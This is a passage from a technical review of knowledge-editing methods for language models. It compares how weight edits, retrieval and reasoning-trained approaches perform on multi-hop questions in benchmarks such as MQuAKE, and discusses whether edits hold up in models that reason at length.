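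Writing down the bridge removes both obstacles for edits to a few layers. The model runs through all its layers again for every new token, so the second look-up starts at the first layer with "United Kingdom" already in the text. An edit near the top, such as WISE's, is then no longer too late, and an early edit can act on a subject that the question leaves out. For example, after the edit that changes Spain's capital to Hartford, a model that writes "Picasso was a citizen of Spain" runs the word "Spain" through the edited layers.

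Yao and colleagues explain the benefit similarly. They add that models keep much of their knowledge in early layers and can use it better when answering simple subquestions. But they also say the written steps are still sometimes inconsistent.

### Written reasoning after an edit to the weights

Zhong and colleagues tested this on GPT-J when they introduced MQuAKE. The table gives multi-hop accuracy in percent, with and without written reasoning.

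| Method | MQuAKE-CF: direct | MQuAKE-CF: written | MQuAKE-T: direct | MQuAKE-T: written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 40.5 | 39.5 | 34.3 | 46.8 |
| MEND | 8.0 | 11.7 | 16.0 | 38.2 |
| ROME | 7.4 | 19.9 | 0.3 | 11.3 |
| MEMIT | 7.0 | 11.8 | 0.3 | 4.8 |

Writing out the steps helped after every kind of edit, but usually only a little. The model edited with ROME could usually recall all the facts it needed, yet it answered only 19.9% of the MQuAKE-CF cases correctly this way. Part of the shortfall is because GPT-J is an old model that reasons poorly in writing even with its original facts. The rest suggests that a model can recall a new fact when asked for it directly but still fail to produce it in the middle of a chain of reasoning.

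### Looking the fact up

MeLLo, from the same paper, leaves the weights alone and keeps the edits as sentences in a searchable store. For the Mathews question, it would work as follows:

1. The model writes a first subquestion, "What country was Eddie Mathews a citizen of?"
2. It gives a tentative answer from its own knowledge, "the United States".
3. A retriever finds the stored sentence closest to the subquestion, which says that Mathews is a citizen of the United Kingdom.
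4. The model checks whether this sentence contradicts its answer. Here it does, so the model changes the answer to the United Kingdom and goes on to ask for that country's capital.

If the closest stored sentence is about something else, the model should keep its own answer. With one case in the store at a time, MeLLo scored 38.9% on MQuAKE-CF with GPT-J, almost the same as the unedited model's score on its original facts, and 52.1% with GPT-3.5. With all 3,000 cases in the store, the scores fell to 14.2% and 30.9%, probably in part because some of MQuAKE's cases conflict with each other. On the real changes in MQuAKE-T, the score with GPT-3.5 fell only from 91.1% to 85.5%.

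MeLLo's much lower scores in CaKE's tests are weak evidence about looking facts up in general. Even Llama-3-70B using MeLLo scored only 6.4% on the 3,000-case sample. It also got 8.0% of the single facts right, compared with 75.6% before the edits, so the procedure itself was evidently failing.

### Training a model to use the facts it receives

Reason-KE, from *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2025), trains the model for this task instead of relying on a prompt alone. The prompt contains the new facts, sometimes with irrelevant ones. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to restate the facts, decide which are relevant, apply those, and then reason to an answer. DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, wrote the training examples.

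The method's headline score on MQuAKE-CF, 90.2%, is an average over questions of two to four hops and three levels of distraction. Wu and colleagues also trained a version that gives only the answer:

| | No irrelevant facts | Some | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason-KE | 93.8% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| Answer only | 92.0% | 50.6% | 38.4% |

When the prompt contains only the right facts, the written steps add less than two points. In this test, they mainly help the model ignore irrelevant facts. The prompt always includes the facts the question needs, so the test doesn't cover retrieval failures. Wu and colleagues also tested MeLLo, running it on the much larger DeepSeek-V3 because MeLLo had worked poorly with Qwen. Without irrelevant facts, MeLLo scored 80.9% on two-hop questions but only 9.3% on four-hop ones.

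In 1,852 of the 3,000 test cases, one of the supplied facts contains the final answer. Reason-KE gets about 97% of these right at every number of irrelevant facts tested, which Wu and colleagues take as evidence that it doesn't depend on having the answer in the prompt. But combined with the overall scores, this implies that nearly all of the accuracy lost to irrelevant facts is lost on the other 1,148 cases, where the model has to work out the answer. Accuracy on those cases falls from about 89% with no irrelevant facts to 73% with the most.

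Wu and colleagues may have trained their model on its test questions. They used all 9,218 MQuAKE-CF cases for training and say that none of them appear in the 3,000-case test, but Zhong and colleagues, who built both sets, describe the 3,000 cases as a subset of MQuAKE-CF. *Reason-KE++*, a follow-up from later in 2025, adds reinforcement learning on the reasoning steps and reports an average gain of about 5%.

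Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, combine written reasoning with a retriever. Their method, CoT2Edit, first fine-tunes a model on examples of written reasoning with new facts, then uses reinforcement learning to reward correct answers in the right format. After this training, a new fact only has to be added to the store that the retriever searches.

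Fu and colleagues report 92% for Llama-3-8B on an MQuAKE measure they call neighbourhood success. They discuss this score as evidence of multi-hop reasoning, but the measure can't be the usual multi-hop accuracy, because AlphaEdit scores 74% on it, while Yao and colleagues found that AlphaEdit answered only about 10% of multi-hop cases with a similar model.

Two other systems try to keep the chain of steps correct. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing via Critic-Guided Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes CARE, which addresses the risk that one wrong early retrieval spoils every later step. A second component, the critic, checks each step and the whole chain, and can send the model back to an earlier point. *EchoEdit* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph of the facts that an edit may affect to guide a smaller model's plan. Both papers report better results than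 earlier methods on versions of MQuAKE.

### Why these scores can't be ranked against CaKE's or LEGIBLE's

Reason-KE scored 90% and CaKE 61% with the same model and apparently the same sample, but the two tests require different things of the model.

| Method | Where the model gets the new fact | Written steps | Trained on MQuAKE questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaKE | Its weights | No | No |
| LEGIBLE | Its weights | No | No |
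| MeLLo | A searchable store | Yes | No |
| Reason-KE | The prompt | Yes | Yes |
| CoT2Edit | A searchable store | Yes | Yes |

Reason-KE's prompt for the Mathews question already contains the words "United Kingdom", so the model can represent the country as it would in any other text. LEGIBLE has to train the model to do this without the name. The answer-only version of Reason-KE shows how much having the name can help, although training on the benchmark's questions may also have raised its score. LEGIBLE's 71%, by contrast, covers only two-hop questions with an edited first hop, where repeating the new object gives the wrong answer.

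A fairer comparison would use one model and one set of questions, with no training on the benchmark and the same limit on answer length. Liu and colleagues came closer to this when they compared PropMEND with putting the new fact in the prompt. The prompt did far better when both the entities and the relations were unfamiliar, which is good evidence that supplying a fact as text generalizes better than editing the weights with PropMEND.

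### Do edits survive in models that reason at length?

The evidence so far suggests that edits to the weights work less well in models that always reason before answering, even though they should work especially well in such models if written reasoning turns every question into one-hop steps. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to write out long reasoning. After a single edit with AlphaEdit, this model gave the new answer 43% of the time, compared with 83% for the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With ROME, the figures were 36% and 80%.

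The reasoning model did much better when it could look the fact up. SCR, a simple retrieval method, reached 85%. On questions about an edit's consequences, SCR scored 42%, ROME 18% and AlphaEdit 9%. Ren and colleagues stopped the reasoning model after 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off some answers. But SCR had the same limit, so the limit can't explain the whole difference unless the edits also made the model reason for longer. AlphaEdit's lower score probably isn't due to a general loss of reasoning ability, since even 100 edits left the model's average score on mathematics tests almost unchanged (53.1% against 53.5%).

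Their examples show how reasoning can undo an edit. One edit places the star Tau Herculis in an invented constellation, "Hornax". The model first answers Hornax, then says this is the Latin name for Hercules and concludes that the answer is Hercules, the original fact. Another edit changes the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth, from Oedipus to Dagobert. The model writes "Dagobert", then changes its answer to Clovis I. Clovis and Dagobert were both Frankish kings, so the new name seems to have led the model to related information it already stored.

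An edited model can return to the old fact even without long reasoning. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes edited models that answer correctly until the prompt includes certain context. For instance, after an edit changes who the US president is, adding "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" to the prompt can bring back the old answer. The paper attributes this partly to later attention layers, which carry information about the old fact to the last token. A reasoning model writes much of its own context, so it could trigger the same reversal itself.

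The model could also work out the old fact. *ThinkEval* (2025) calls a fact "deep edited" up to n steps if nobody can deduce the old version from the model's remaining knowledge in n steps or fewer. After an edit to Mathews's citizenship, the model still stores the fact that he was born in Texas, and if it reasons carefully, it may conclude that he was American. Supplying the new fact in the prompt doesn't remove the stored birthplace either.

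These failures aren't inevitable. After Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3 with their story-based method, it could use most new facts in written reasoning, though invented edits required training on full reasoning as well as answers. Ren and colleagues mostly tested invented edits that contradicted what the model knew, so an edit about a real change of prime minister might hold up better during reasoning than the "Hornax" edit did.

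Ren and colleagues didn't include CaKE or the other circuit-aware methods. Yao and colleagues leave reflective reasoning to future work, and there seems to be no published test of LEGIBLE or MCircKE in a reasoning model. LEGIBLE changes what the model represents when it reads a description of the bridge. This might make the new fact more stable during reasoning, but LEGIBLE doesn't remove the related facts that support the old one.

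Ordinary accuracy scores can also hide the problem. *CRANE* (2026), which studies reasoning models that handle images and text, points out that standard tests never inspect the reasoning. It uses another language model to judge the whole chain of reasoning. Li and colleagues, who developed CODE, count how often a model refutes its own edit and check whether it states each intermediate fact correctly.

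Facts in the prompt can disturb reasoning too. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that a conflicting fact can make a model stop partway or follow a different plan. The paper measured how closely the written steps matched the expected ones on 300 MQuAKE questions, where 1 is a perfect match. None of the methods tested scored above 0.65, including MEMIT, so the problem also affects edits to the weights.

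### What each approach offers

Looking facts up is currently the safer choice for someone who can run a store of facts and accept longer answers. Deleting a sentence from the store reverses an edit. Because the weights don't change, facts about neighbouring subjects stay intact, whereas fine-tuning often damages them. MeLLo works even with models whose weights are private. A separate LoRA is also easy to remove, but it becomes harder to remove once its changes are merged with hundreds of others.

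Retrieval requires the system to find every relevant fact, and the extra text slows each answer. Ren and colleagues found that edits to the weights added no delay to answers, while retrieval did. In a comparison by Fu and colleagues, CoT2Edit took about a fifth longer to answer than AlphaEdit, though it avoided AlphaEdit's much longer editing time. Changing the weights could therefore save time when a system edits a fact once and then answers millions of short questions about it.

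The stronger argument for latent use is that some facts matter when nobody thinks to look them up. Suppose an edit has changed Eddie Mathews's citizenship, and a user asks the model to check a long article for mistakes. One sentence assumes that he was American. A retriever that searches with the user's request may not find the edit, and nothing prompts the model to write a subquestion about his citizenship. If the weights held a usable version of the new fact, the model might detect the mistake as it processed the article. MQuAKE can't measure whether any method achieves this, because its questions are always about a consequence of the edit.
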